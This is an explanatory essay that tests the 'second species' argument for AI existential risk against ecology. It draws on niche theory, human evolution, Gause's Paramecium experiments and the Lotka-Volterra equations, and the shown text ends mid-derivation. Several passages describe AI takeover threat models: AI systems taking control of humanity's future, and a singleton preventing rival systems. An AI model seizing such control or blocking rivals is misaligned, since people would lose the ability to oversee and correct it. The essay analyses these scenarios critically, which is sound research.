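# Whether advanced AI systems would displace other agents from the cognitive niche

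## The question and the argument to be tested

Biologists use the term "cognitive niche" for the way humans live, by reasoning about cause and effect, making tools, using language and cooperating. Other animals depend mostly on fixed adaptations of the body, and humans are now the only species in the cognitive niche. An AI system that reasoned, planned and invented better than people do would enter the same niche. The question is whether it would displace people, or other AI systems, from it.

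Our species is about 300,000 years old, and at least six other kinds of human were alive in its early days, according to *Inside the hunt for the other humans* (Larmer, 2025). By about 40,000 years ago, only ours remained. *Why Is Homo sapiens the Sole Surviving Member of the Human Family?* (Kate Wong, Scientific American, 2018) recounts the same history and adds that Neanderthal DNA still makes up about 2 percent of the genomes of Eurasians.

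Humans' closest living relatives are the great apes. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) lists all seven species covered in a report for CITES, the treaty that regulates international trade in endangered wildlife, as Endangered or Critically Endangered. Their future now depends largely on what people decide to do. *A New IUCN Green Status Assessment on the Eastern Gorilla* (Solarz, 2026) reports that mountain gorillas have increased from 620 to more than 1,000 under long protection. Grauer's gorilla, the other eastern subspecies, has declined substantially across much of its range in the past two decades. Its numbers would probably fall fast if conservation work for it shrank or stopped, according to Senckenberg, the natural history museum in Frankfurt.

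### The second species argument

Several writers on AI take this record as a warning. Their reasoning goes by the name of the "second species" argument, and Katja Grace, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, lays it out in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. It is one of the ten arguments in Grace and Young's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024). It has three steps:

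- Humans dominate other animals, to the point that when people and animals want the same land, people usually get it. The main reason is that humans have superior cognitive abilities.
- So if another "species" appeared with cognitive abilities superior to those of humans, humans would lose control over the future, and the future would lose most of its value.
- AI will replace humans as the "species" with the greatest cognitive abilities.

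The worry that AI systems would displace other agents dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) quotes that lecture and argues that intelligence gives people power over other species, that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that they therefore face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves.

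Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already named this "the gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that the gorilla's ancestors accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Bostrom makes the same comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would come to depend on a superintelligent machine. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell added that he could think of few cases, perhaps none, in which the party supposedly in control was less intelligent than the party under control.

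The name comes from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Ngo breaks the argument into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; the goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will end up in control of humanity's future. He argues only that there is a significant chance of all this happening without a concerted effort to prevent it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opens his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) by reducing the argument to a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He finds the intuition useful but calls the logic "very far from airtight".

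Grace and her co-authors list some gaps in the argument. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to have dominated them in any sense. "Cognitive abilities" is also a very broad phrase, and it covers abilities that do not lead to dominance, such as a calculator's superhuman arithmetic. And human dominance may owe less to individual intelligence than to what people communicate and store in culture and artefacts.

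Elephants and moths want almost none of the same things, so the elephant's greater intelligence gives it no reason to push the moth out. The missing condition is that superior ability displaces a neighbour only where both depend on something scarce. This is an ecological idea, and some writers have already put the case about AI in ecological terms. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects natural selection to produce AIs that behave like an invasive species and leave people "a displaced, second-class species", though he allows that altruistic AIs might be the fittest, or that humans might keep control of which AIs are fit. Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, a blog essay he wrote with the AI model Claude, applies competitive exclusion, the principle that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. He thinks people and AIs are competing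 for land, but only temporarily, because AIs will find better sources of energy in space.

### Niche, limiting resource, agent

A population's niche is the set of conditions and resources it needs to persist, together with its own effects on them. That definition joins ideas which ecologists developed separately, and Hamilton (2025), in *Scaling the human niche*, reviews three of them:

- For Joseph Grinnell, who defined the term in 1917, the niche belongs to the environment: it consists of the constraints within which an organism can occur.
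- Charles Elton put the weight on the role a species plays among the others around it.
- G. Evelyn Hutchinson made the niche a property of the organism: the range of conditions, along as many dimensions as matter, within which its population can grow.

Hutchinson also distinguished the conditions a species could tolerate from the smaller range it occupies because of competitors and predators. Humans do not fit this scheme well. People live in Antarctic stations and in orbit, so the range they occupy may be larger than the one their bodies evolved to tolerate, which should be impossible on Hutchinson's definitions. Hamilton concludes that the boundaries of the human niche depend on the time and context, since the niche has been growing for hundreds of thousands of years. People make many of the conditions they live in, which is one reason to count a population's effects on its surroundings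 as part of its niche.

A limiting resource is one whose scarcity holds down a population's growth. In soil with plenty of water but little nitrogen, nitrogen is the limiting resource, so more rain will not produce more plants. Two populations can therefore share many resources without competing, as long as those resources are not limiting. For humans, the possible limiting resources go well beyond food. Hamilton puts average energy use outside the body across countries at about 3,600 watts per person in 2014, ranging from 200 watts in South Sudan to 26,000 in Qatar. For AI systems, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, name computational resources, capital and attention as the things that lineages of models compete for. A lineage is a line of models in which each generation derives from the one before.

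Russell defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, and he applies the word to humans, robots, software, corporations, nations and thermostats. So an AI system, the company that runs it and the state that regulates the company are all agents, and one can gain while another loses. For example, a company may prosper by replacing its whole staff with software. Whether people have lost out to AI in that case depends on whether one considers the staff or the owners.

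### Four meanings of displacement

Writers on this subject use words such as "displaced" and "outcompeted" for outcomes that differ a great deal. Four are worth keeping apart.

Extinction is the plainest: the population dies out, as the Neanderthals did.

Loss of control means that a population persists while others decide its future. The standard example is the mountain gorilla, whose numbers have grown by more than half, but whose growth depends on protection that people could withdraw. A population can therefore do well by abundance, the usual measure in ecology, and still have lost control.

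A population loses its economic role when others do its work better or more cheaply, so that nobody has a reason to pay for it. Working horses lost theirs to tractors and lorries, and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at Toronto, fears something similar for people. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* describes his warning that AI could quietly outcompete humans in every corner of society, without the abrupt takeover that AI companies are trying to prevent. But a loss of economic role need not bring a loss of control. If AI systems did all the paid work while people lived on the proceeds, wrote the laws and could switch the systems off, people would have no economic role but would still be in charge. People could also lose control while keeping their jobs, if they worked in companies whose AI managers no shareholder, court or government could overrule.

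Preventing new rivals means keeping newcomers out while leaving existing agents in place. An AI system might harm no person or existing company, yet stop anyone from training another system as capable as itself. The most complete form of this would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy.

Extinction entails two of the other outcomes, since an extinct population controls nothing and does no work, but none of the other three entails extinction. Extinction could also happen without economic decline, for example if an engineered disease killed people whose labour was still in demand. Extinction would not by itself stop new AI systems from arising among the survivors of the contest. Evidence that AI is taking over jobs is therefore not yet evidence that people will lose control, and still less that they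 will die out.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms the second species argument can take a more exact form, in which each step is open to separate examination.

1. **Living by knowledge is a niche with limited resources.** Those who live this way need things that run short, such as energy, land, computing hardware, money or attention. If nothing they need were scarce, one agent's success would cost the others nothing.
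2. **Agents in this niche overlap enough for one to exclude another.** Overlap here means how far two populations limit each other compared with how far each limits itself. Two agents may both live by knowledge and still depend on different scarce things, as two trades in one town can both prosper.
3. **An advanced AI system would be the better competitor, or would secure the niche first.** These are two separate routes to the same place. On the first, the system wins because it makes better use of what is scarce. On the second, it wins because it arrived early and took hold, and a later rival of equal or greater ability finds no opening.
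4. **Its advantages would not reach rivals fast enough to keep them in contention.** Discoveries spread by imitation, publication, leaks, trade and staff who change employers. A leader whose rivals learn everything it knows within weeks is in a weaker position than one that keeps its methods to itself for years.
5. **The logic holds for artificial agents as it does for species.** Ecologists worked out the theory of competition for organisms that are born, reproduce and die. Developers can copy an AI system, edit it or merge it with another, and it is not obvious what should then count as one competitor or as two.

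Unlike Ngo's argument, this version does not depend on AI systems having goals that conflict with human ones. Competition for a limiting resource can displace people even if the AI systems are not hostile to them or interested in them at all, just as a tree can shade out the grass beneath it. Goals still matter to the second premise, because they help determine which resources an AI system would seek and how much of them it would take.

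The premises lead towards two conclusions that people often conflate. One is that AI displaces people, and the other is that one AI system displaces all other AI systems. AI could displace people while thousands of systems kept competing with one another, which is roughly the future Hendrycks fears. One system could also displace every other system while people kept their current position, or even while it worked for them.

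The same fact can also support one conclusion and weaken the other, as with the fourth premise, on the spread of knowledge. If every advance reaches rival developers quickly, a single system is less likely to stay ahead of the rest. But the quick spread also makes the most capable systems widely available, which may be worse than one slow-moving leader for people whose work or influence those systems can replace. The spread would help people keep up only if they could use the new knowledge themselves or direct the systems that do.

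Any argument that a single AI system would win out has to start from the fact that the leading developers are currently close together. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have public models near the frontier, and the best freely downloadable models are some months behind. The strongest systems work as agents that often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also work in very large groups. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. They also point out that agents of one lineage may share the same model weights and hardware, so one failure could affect them all at once.

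## What the cognitive niche is, and whether it is one niche

*The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling* (Tooby and DeVore, 1987) introduced the term "cognitive niche" to explain how humans get their food. It starts from the fact that nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which is worse off for losing it. (Fruit is the main exception, because plants benefit when animals carry their seeds away.) So plants have evolved poisons, and prey animals have evolved speed, armour and burrowing.

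### Reasoning against fixed defences

Organisms inherit these defences through their genes and cannot change them within a lifetime. Most predators' methods of attack also have to evolve, and each small step must bring some advantage of its own, so both sides change slowly.

Humans can change their method of attack in an afternoon. A person who understands why a root is poisonous or where a burrow leads can plan a series of actions that no human has tried before, including steps that would be useless on their own. Tooby and DeVore call these "surprise" attacks. They say these attacks gave people access to thousands of new foods, such as nuts, tubers, shellfish, bone marrow and animals too fast to catch without an ambush. They also think the difference in speed explains the surge of extinctions that followed humans into new habitats.

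Flexible behaviour would not have been enough, because almost everything an animal could try is useless or harmful. In their view, people rely on a mental model of cause and effect to reject most bad ideas without trying them.

The psychologist Pinker (2010) developed the idea further in *The cognitive niche*. One of his examples is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance. They fan smoke into it, see where the smoke comes out, block those exits with earth and listen for the animal moving underground. On one hunt, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo. Pinker remarks that the hunters had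 inherited some of this technique and made up the rest on the spot.

Pinker argues that three human abilities evolved together, each making the others more valuable: technical know-how, cooperation between people who are not relatives, and language with grammar. They are linked because knowledge is what economists call a nonrival good, meaning that people can share it without losing it. Someone who teaches another person to fish, for example, can still fish. Language therefore let people give others something very valuable while giving up little themselves, which made cooperation worthwhile. Cooperation in turn made language more useful, since people gain little from informing an enemy.

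Why did this happen to the ancestors of humans and not to some other animal? Pinker warns that a unique event is hard to explain with any confidence, but he suggests three conditions:

- **Hands.** Human ancestors had grasping hands and walked upright before their brains expanded, so any improvement in imagination could go straight into making and carrying tools.
- **Meat.** It is rich food for a brain that is expensive to run, and it takes more cleverness to outwit an animal than a fruit.
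- **Group living.** Companions could share skills, and living with them also rewarded the social intelligence needed to cooperate without being cheated.

He could cite comparisons across species in which intelligence goes with meat eating and larger groups, but he knew of no such study for hands. Tooby and DeVore had asked why the other great apes, which also have good hands, did not evolve the same way. They suggested that forests offer much less meat than the savannah, and that a solitary animal such as the orangutan gains less from a discovery because it has few companions to share it with.

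### The cultural niche

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that people are cleverer than other animals but deny that this explains human success. They ask the reader to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Inuit there sewed clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They burned seal fat in soapstone lamps because they had no wood for fuel. They had only driftwood, horn and antler to make bows, so they lashed a web of sinew to the back of each bow to keep it from breaking when bent. Boyd and his colleagues do not believe that anyone could work all this out alone, and they offer natural experiments as evidence.

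In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out from Britain with two ships and three years' food to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the winter of 1846. When food ran short the men set off on foot, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and handle dog sleds. He and his crew survived and completed the first voyage through the passage.

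This comparison is imperfect. Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen's party numbered seven, so the island's seals would have fed Amundsen's party for much longer. Men with scurvy are also too sick to invent a new way of life.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide a better test, because the people and the place stayed the same while the knowledge disappeared. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the group's older members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and no fishing spears of the usual Inuit kind. The Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish that filled their streams. They remembered that the missing tools had existed but could not recreate them. About 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and brought the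 tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their shrinking population began to grow. The epidemic may account for some of the population decline, but it does not explain why intelligent people who needed kayaks went without them for 40 years.

Defenders of the cognitive niche do not deny that people learn from one another. They treat it as a way of spreading the cost of a discovery over everyone who uses it. Boyd and colleagues reply that, in evolutionary models, copying brings a population no lasting benefit if all it does is save effort. The reasoning goes like this:

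1. When copying is rare, copiers learn from people who have tested things for themselves. They get the same benefit at a lower cost, so copying spreads.
2. As it spreads, more and more copiers learn from other copiers.
3. Meanwhile conditions change, and what they copy is increasingly out of date.
4. Copying stops spreading once the harm from stale information cancels out the effort saved. At that point the population does no better on average than one in which nobody copies.

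Copying must therefore do something more, and they think it does so in several ways. People can reason for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it is not. Small improvements can add up over generations. People can also copy whoever is most successful without knowing which of that person's habits led to the success.

Their account of the kayak keel shows how little understanding this can require. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a hunter in West Greenland, fixed a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak, in imitation of a European ship's rudder, to steady it for shooting. It did not work well. Younger hunters copied it badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their plates below the waterline. These plates turned out to hold the kayak steady enough for a gun, and hunters spent the next 50 years improving them.

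Experiments with puzzle boxes are consistent with this. When an adult demonstrates how to open a box and includes some pointless steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones. The chimpanzees open the box with fewer wasted steps, but the children's habit would preserve a technique such as making a sinew-backed bow, even though a learner may never find out why it works.

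The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Boyd and colleagues say their evidence rules out intelligence as the whole explanation, and Pinker never said it was. They disagree about how much weight to give cultural evolution, which Pinker sees no need to give a primary role. Some of his evidence could support either side. He cites data showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more than they bring in until age 18 and do not reach their peak until 32, which is what one would expect if hunters learned most of their skill from other people.

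Whiten and Erdal (2012), in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, take a position between the two. They ask how a medium-sized ape without claws or great speed could hunt large animals in competition with lions and other specialists. Their answer is that it hunted as a group, using cooperation, equality, language, accumulated culture and the ability to work out what others are thinking. They surveyed accounts of 24 hunter-gatherer societies on four continents and found that people shared food across the whole band in all but one. Gatherers told the hunters what animals they had seen, and everyone used this to plan the next day. Whiten and Erdal therefore treat the band, typically about 30 people, as a single predator. Accumulated culture, which Boyd and colleagues stress, is in their view one of the things that support it.

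### What each account implies for a machine

If people occupy the cognitive niche mainly because of individual reasoning, a machine that reasoned better than people would compete with them as soon as it had some means of acting. It could start with very little knowledge and work out the rest.

If success in the niche depends mainly on accumulated knowledge, the same machine without that knowledge would be in the position of Franklin's crew. An agent's place in the niche would then depend on whether it can use the existing knowledge and add to it. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text, so they start with a large share of what people have written down, but not with what people never wrote down or what companies and governments keep secret. Adding new knowledge often takes a laboratory, a factory or a field trial as well as thought, and whoever controls them can refuse access.

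This account also suggests that people who left a skill to machines for a generation could lose it, regardless of how clever the machines are. Like the Polar Inuit, they might know that their grandparents could do something but be unable to do it themselves.

On Whiten and Erdal's view, the competitors are groups, so it is a mistake to compare one machine with one person. A company whose staff use AI systems well is one competitor, and the systems make it stronger. The systems compete with the staff only if the company can do without the staff.

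### One niche, or a way into many

The first premise of the argument is that living by knowledge is a niche with limited resources. Pinker calls the cognitive niche a "loose extension" of the ecological term. Most niches consist of particular conditions, such as a range of temperatures or a type of prey, but Pinker defines the cognitive niche as the opportunity to exploit any environment by understanding how it works. By that definition, an Inuit seal hunter and a Yanomamö armadillo hunter share a niche, although they cannot compete for food.

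Anthropologists have had a very similar argument about human ancestors. In 1950 the biologist Ernst Mayr applied competitive exclusion to the hominids (humans and their extinct relatives). The anthropologist Wolpoff later developed the idea and in 1968 named it the "single species hypothesis". The hypothesis held that culture was the hominid niche and that two species could not share a niche, so competition would probably leave only one culture-bearing species at a time.

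Fossils from Koobi Fora in Kenya refuted the single species hypothesis. Leakey and Walker (1976), in *Australopithecus, Homo erectus and the single species hypothesis*, reported unequivocal remains of *Homo erectus* there from the same period as a heavily built *Australopithecus*. Winterhalder (1981), in *Hominid paleoecology and competitive exclusion*, then criticized the reasoning behind the hypothesis, writing that equating niche with culture "has no analytic meaning". He expected, from ecological theory, that a hominid facing a competitor would first move to different patches of the same habitat, perhaps at different times, and that over many generations the two would come to eat different foods.

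The Koobi Fora fossils do not prove that two species could both live mainly by knowledge and coexist, since *Australopithecus* may have relied on knowledge much less. But the hypothesis went wrong in assuming, without showing why, that two species that both live by culture must need the same scarce thing. The argument about AI is weakest at the same step.

More recent work also suggests that knowledge creates niches as well as filling them. In most vertebrates, new species appear more slowly as niches fill. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) found the opposite in the genus *Homo*, where new species appeared faster when more species already existed. In Archaeology's *What Factors Drove Human Evolution?* (2024), van Holstein suggests that tools, fire and new ways of hunting let these species open new niches without first evolving new bodies.

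Separate niches don't guarantee safety for those who live in them, because a sufficiently able generalist can enter many niches and win in each. Mayr, whom Scientific American quotes, thought that humans had "specialized in despecialization" and that this one species filled every niche open to a creature of its kind. Tooby and DeVore similarly think that two to three million years ago there were several specialist hominids, some living on meat and others on underground roots, until one branch became so good at solving problems in general that it beat the specialists.

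The cognitive niche is better understood as a means of entering many niches than as a single niche. An AI system would have to compete for each of these niches separately, and the results can differ. A system that displaced people from writing software would not thereby displace them from nursing, where patients may care who looks after them.

There may be no correct number of niches. Wakil and Justus (2022), in *The 'niche' in niche-based theorizing*, point out that Grinnell's and Elton's definitions are too vague to show where one niche ends and another begins. Hutchinson's definition is clear, but it ties each niche to a particular species, so a vacant niche is impossible by definition. They conclude that ecologists' theories of competition never needed the word. The question about AI doesn't need it either, since we can ask how much less of each scarce resource people have when AI systems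 have more.

### What runs short

Knowledge is a poor candidate for the limiting resource, because one group's knowledge does not use up another's. A lack of it can still hold a population down, as it did the Polar Inuit, who went short of food beside streams full of fish. When newcomers from Baffin Island with better tools settled in the same habitat, the Polar Inuit population grew. A more knowledgeable neighbour can therefore be good for a population, but these newcomers were few and the residents could learn from them, so the same may not hold for advanced AI.

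Competition has to be over the things that knowledge helps people get. For foragers these were mainly food and the land that supplied it, since once one band killed a caribou, no other band could have it. In presenting the second species argument, AI Impacts mentions only conflicts over land. Modern agents depend on more than food and land.

| Resource | Why people need it | Why AI systems or their owners need it | Can the supply grow? |
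|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Food, housing | Sites for data centres and power stations | Hardly at all, though yields can rise |
| Energy | Heating, transport, farming | Running and cooling computers | Yes, over years |
| Chips | Phones, cars, machinery | Running at all | Yes, as fast as factories allow |
| Money | Buying everything else | Paying for chips, power and staff | Yes, but a larger share for one party is a smaller share for others |
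| Attention | Friendship, customers, votes | Users and revenue | No, beyond the waking hours of the population |
| Legal control | Keeping what they have | Permission to operate and expand | No, since only one party can have the final say |

The overlap between what people need and what AI systems need varies a great deal by resource. Chips matter most to competition between AI systems, which cannot run without them, whereas people lived without them until the twentieth century. People and AI systems compete more directly for energy because households and data centres can draw on the same grid, but new power stations can ease that competition. The need for people's attention depends on what a system is used for, since a chatbot company needs it and a system that controls a chemical plant does not.

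Legal control differs from the rest because whoever has it can allocate everything else. A plant that takes up nitrogen more efficiently gets the nitrogen, and no law protects its neighbour's share. A farmer who owns a field can keep it even if a data centre would make more money there, or sell it and live on the proceeds, but a tenant on the same field can do neither. Among people, therefore, those who use a resource better displace others only through prices, laws or force, and people's protection depends on what they own and whether the law is still enforced.

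The first premise is true in the sense that everyone who lives by knowledge needs scarce resources. But it does not show that they must all compete for any single resource.

### Why cleverer animals do not usually win

A different objection is that intelligence rarely brings dominance elsewhere in nature. Elephants have not displaced moths, but they have no reason to. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, gives the example of chimpanzees, which live alongside leopards and lions and are presumably cleverer, but quite often get killed by them. Its author knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area wipes out the others or runs the local ecosystem. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also disputes the assumption that more intelligent species "naturally" drive less intelligent ones extinct. Its authors know of no species other than humans that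 has done so.

The leopard example does not test competition for a limiting resource, because leopards prey on chimpanzees and the two do not live on the same food. Whiten and Erdal describe a fairer test, in which human ancestors began hunting the same large prey as the big carnivores. The cleverer newcomers did very well, though lions still exist.

Even when two animals want the same thing, the cleverer one may not get it. A commenter on the forum post brings up the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why rivals so often back down without a serious fight. The game is also called Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves and loses. A driver who has visibly locked the steering wheel will beat a driver who can think, because the thinking driver can see that swerving is now the better option.

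The usual reply is that humans crossed a threshold that other animals did not. On this view, chimpanzees and leopards differ far less from each other than either does from a species that builds on what earlier generations knew. Boyd and colleagues offer some support for this. They describe problem-solving ability as varying by degrees, with chimpanzees well ahead of monkeys and monkeys well ahead of opossums, and none of these animals has spread across the world as humans have. But they see a sharp break between humans and even their closest relatives in learning from others. Whiten and Erdal find the break less sharp, since researchers have identified more than 40 local traditions among wild chimpanzees, but they too see an enormous gap in what the two species have built up.

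The timing also suggests that the threshold had more to do with accumulated knowledge than with individual intelligence. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and many large animals are thought to have died out as people arrived. The writer David Chapman, quoted by another commenter, therefore exaggerates when he says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. But farming, cities and writing all appeared in the last 12,000 years or so, a small part of our species' history. A sudden rise in innate intelligence is unlikely to explain changes that came so late and so fast. The second species argument is right that humans dominate other animals, but it attributes too much of that dominance to the individual brain.

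## When one competitor excludes another

The argument's second premise is that agents who live by knowledge overlap enough for one to exclude another. Ecologists have studied this kind of exclusion for about a century, and in simple cases they can calculate when it will happen.

### Two species in a test tube

*Paramecium* is a single-celled pond organism that eats bacteria. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Moscow biologist Georgy Gause asked whether two *Paramecium* species could live together indefinitely on a food supply that he restored to the same level every day. He learned little from his early experiments with protozoa in oat broth, because a change in the broth reversed which species held back the other. He then switched to a salt solution in which bacteria do not multiply, and added a measured dose of bacteria each day.

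He put 20 individuals of *P. aurelia* in some tubes, 20 of the larger *P. caudatum* in others, and 20 of each in the rest. Every day for 25 days, he stirred each tube, took out a tenth of the liquid, counted the *Paramecium* in it and threw the sample away. Then he spun the tube in a centrifuge so that the remaining animals sank to the bottom, and replaced the liquid above them with fresh liquid and bacteria.

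Alone, each species' population grew quickly and then levelled off. In the mixed tubes, both populations grew for about a week, until they were eating all the food. Then *P. caudatum* declined as *P. aurelia* took over its share.

Gause repeated the experiment with less food and a less acidic solution that suited both species better. *P. aurelia* is less than half the size of *P. caudatum*, so he compared total volumes instead of the number of individuals. Grown alone, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64. When he doubled the food, both figures roughly doubled, which showed that food limited the populations. In the mixed tubes, the two species were using all the food by the fifth day, and *P. aurelia* then displaced *P. caudatum* completely. He had only two or three tubes of each kind, but the result was the same every time.

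Gause later found that waste from the bacteria he used as food had been slowing *P. caudatum*. Without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* grew faster than *P. aurelia*, though *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste better. Either species could therefore have won, depending on whether fast growth or tolerance of waste mattered more in a given tube.

In a 1936 review, *The Principles of Biocoenology*, Gause described how *P. aurelia* coexisted with a third species, *P. bursaria*, on a mixed diet of bacteria and yeast. The bacteria floated in the upper part of the tube and the yeast sank to the bottom. *P. aurelia* made better use of the bacteria, and *P. bursaria* made better use of the yeast. Both could live anywhere in the tube, but they formed a stable mixture, and when Gause disturbed the proportions, they usually returned to what they had been. *P. caudatum*, which had lost to *P. aurelia*, also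 survived alongside *P. bursaria*, according to *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources*, a section of a Macmillan biology textbook.

### Hardin's savings bank

Ecologists often call this idea "Gause's principle", although Gause never stated it as a general rule. Hardin (1960) stated it in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He imagined two populations that do not interbreed, live in the same territory and do exactly the same thing there. If one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin thought one always would, because no two things in the real world are precisely equal.

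He argues for this by analogy with compound interest. A bank has only two depositors, and it pays one 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined balance reaches $2 million, the bank takes $1 million, from each depositor in proportion to their holdings. The depositor with the higher rate ends up with all the money, however small the difference in rates. The interest represents reproduction, and the confiscation represents the limits of the environment.

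If the two depositors start with equal balances and the bank pays interest once a year, the favoured depositor needs about 47,000 years to reach 99 percent of the total. That is quick in geological time, which is the scale Hardin had in mind.

No real population grows exponentially without limit, but it would be unfair to criticize Hardin's argument on that ground alone, because his bank caps the total. The cap takes the same fraction from both depositors, though, so neither depositor's growth ever slows because of the size of their own account. The ratio between the accounts therefore grows exponentially without limit, which ruins the poorer depositor.

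Suppose the bank lowers each depositor's interest rate as the accounts grow, instead of confiscating money. It deducts one percentage point for every million dollars in the depositor's own account and half a point for every million in the other account. The basic rates are still 2 and 2.01 percent. The balances settle at about $1.33 million and $1.35 million. The favoured depositor still has the same advantage but ends up only slightly richer, because each balance now slows its own growth more than the other's.

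Gause's tubes worked much like Hardin's original bank. Once the two species were eating all the food, he removed a tenth of each every day, and both grew back on the food this freed. *P. aurelia* had a higher maximum growth rate than *P. caudatum*, 1.12 a day against 0.79, so each time it regained what it had lost and took a little of *P. caudatum*'s share as well.

Hardin did not think anyone could prove or disprove the principle by experiment. If one species dies out, the believer counts that as confirmation. If both survive, the believer concludes that they must differ in some unnoticed way and looks for the difference. Hardin accepted this circularity, and compared the principle to Newton's first law of motion, which physicists cannot test in isolation either. He thought the principle was useful because it requires ecologists to explain every case of coexistence. In *Competitive Exclusion*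 (1960), a reply in the same journal a few months later, L. C. Cole found "little justification" for believing the principle as usually stated, and warned that such a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect important evidence.

Cole's worry also applies to AI. Anyone who predicts that a superior AI system will exclude its "complete competitors" can dismiss every survivor as an incomplete competitor. The prediction is testable only if they specify how complete the competition is. Ecologists use a pair of equations to do this.

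### The Lotka-Volterra equations

The mathematicians Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka worked out the equations in the 1920s and early 1930s. For two populations they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁) / K₂)

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those sizes change over time t.
- r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates per head that each population has when it is very small and has no competitor.
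- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the sizes at which each population levels off when it lives alone.
- a₁₂ measures how much one member of population 2 holds back population 1, compared with how much one member of population 1 does. a₂₁ measures the same thing in the other direction.

If a₁₂ is 0.6, ten members of population 2 take up as much of population 1's room as six members of population 1 would. The large bracket in each equation is the fraction of the room still free, and when it reaches zero the population stops growing.

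Gause measured coefficients like these for two species of yeast, which stop growing when too much of the alcohol they produce builds up. In tubes with oxygen, a given volume of *Schizosaccharomyces* slowed the growth of *Saccharomyces* 1.25 times as much as an equal volume of *Saccharomyces* did. *Schizosaccharomyces* also produced 1.25 times as much alcohol for the same volume, which explains the figure. Without oxygen the coefficient rose to about 3, so how strongly two species compete depends partly on their environment.

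To find out whether two populations can coexist, ecologists let one settle at its carrying capacity, add a few members of the other and see whether the newcomers increase. Then they swap the roles. If each can increase when it is rare, neither can eliminate the other. Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, derives this invasion test from the equations. When population 1 is the newcomer, N₁ is close to zero and N₂ equals K₂, so the bracket in the first equation becomes 1 − a₁₂K₂/K₁. That is positive when:

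K₁ > a₁₂K₂

By the same reasoning, population 2 can enter when:

K₂ > a₂₁K₁

If only one population passes the test, it excludes the other. If neither passes, the one that arrived first remains. A later section covers this second case.

Neither condition includes the growth rates r₁ and r₂, so in this model a population cannot avoid exclusion just by breeding faster. This is surprising given Hardin's bank example. Breeding speed mattered in Gause's tubes because he kept removing animals, and the faster breeder replaced its losses sooner.

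Suppose that K₁ is 1,000 and K₂ is 800, and that both coefficients are 0.6. Population 1 can enter, because 1,000 is more than 0.6 × 800 = 480. Population 2 can also enter, because 800 is more than 0.6 × 1,000 = 600. They coexist, and setting both brackets to zero gives their final sizes:

N₁ = (K₁ − a₁₂K₂) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁) = (1,000 − 480) / 0.64 = 812.5

N₂ = (K₂ − a₂₁K₁) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁) = (800 − 600) / 0.64 = 312.5

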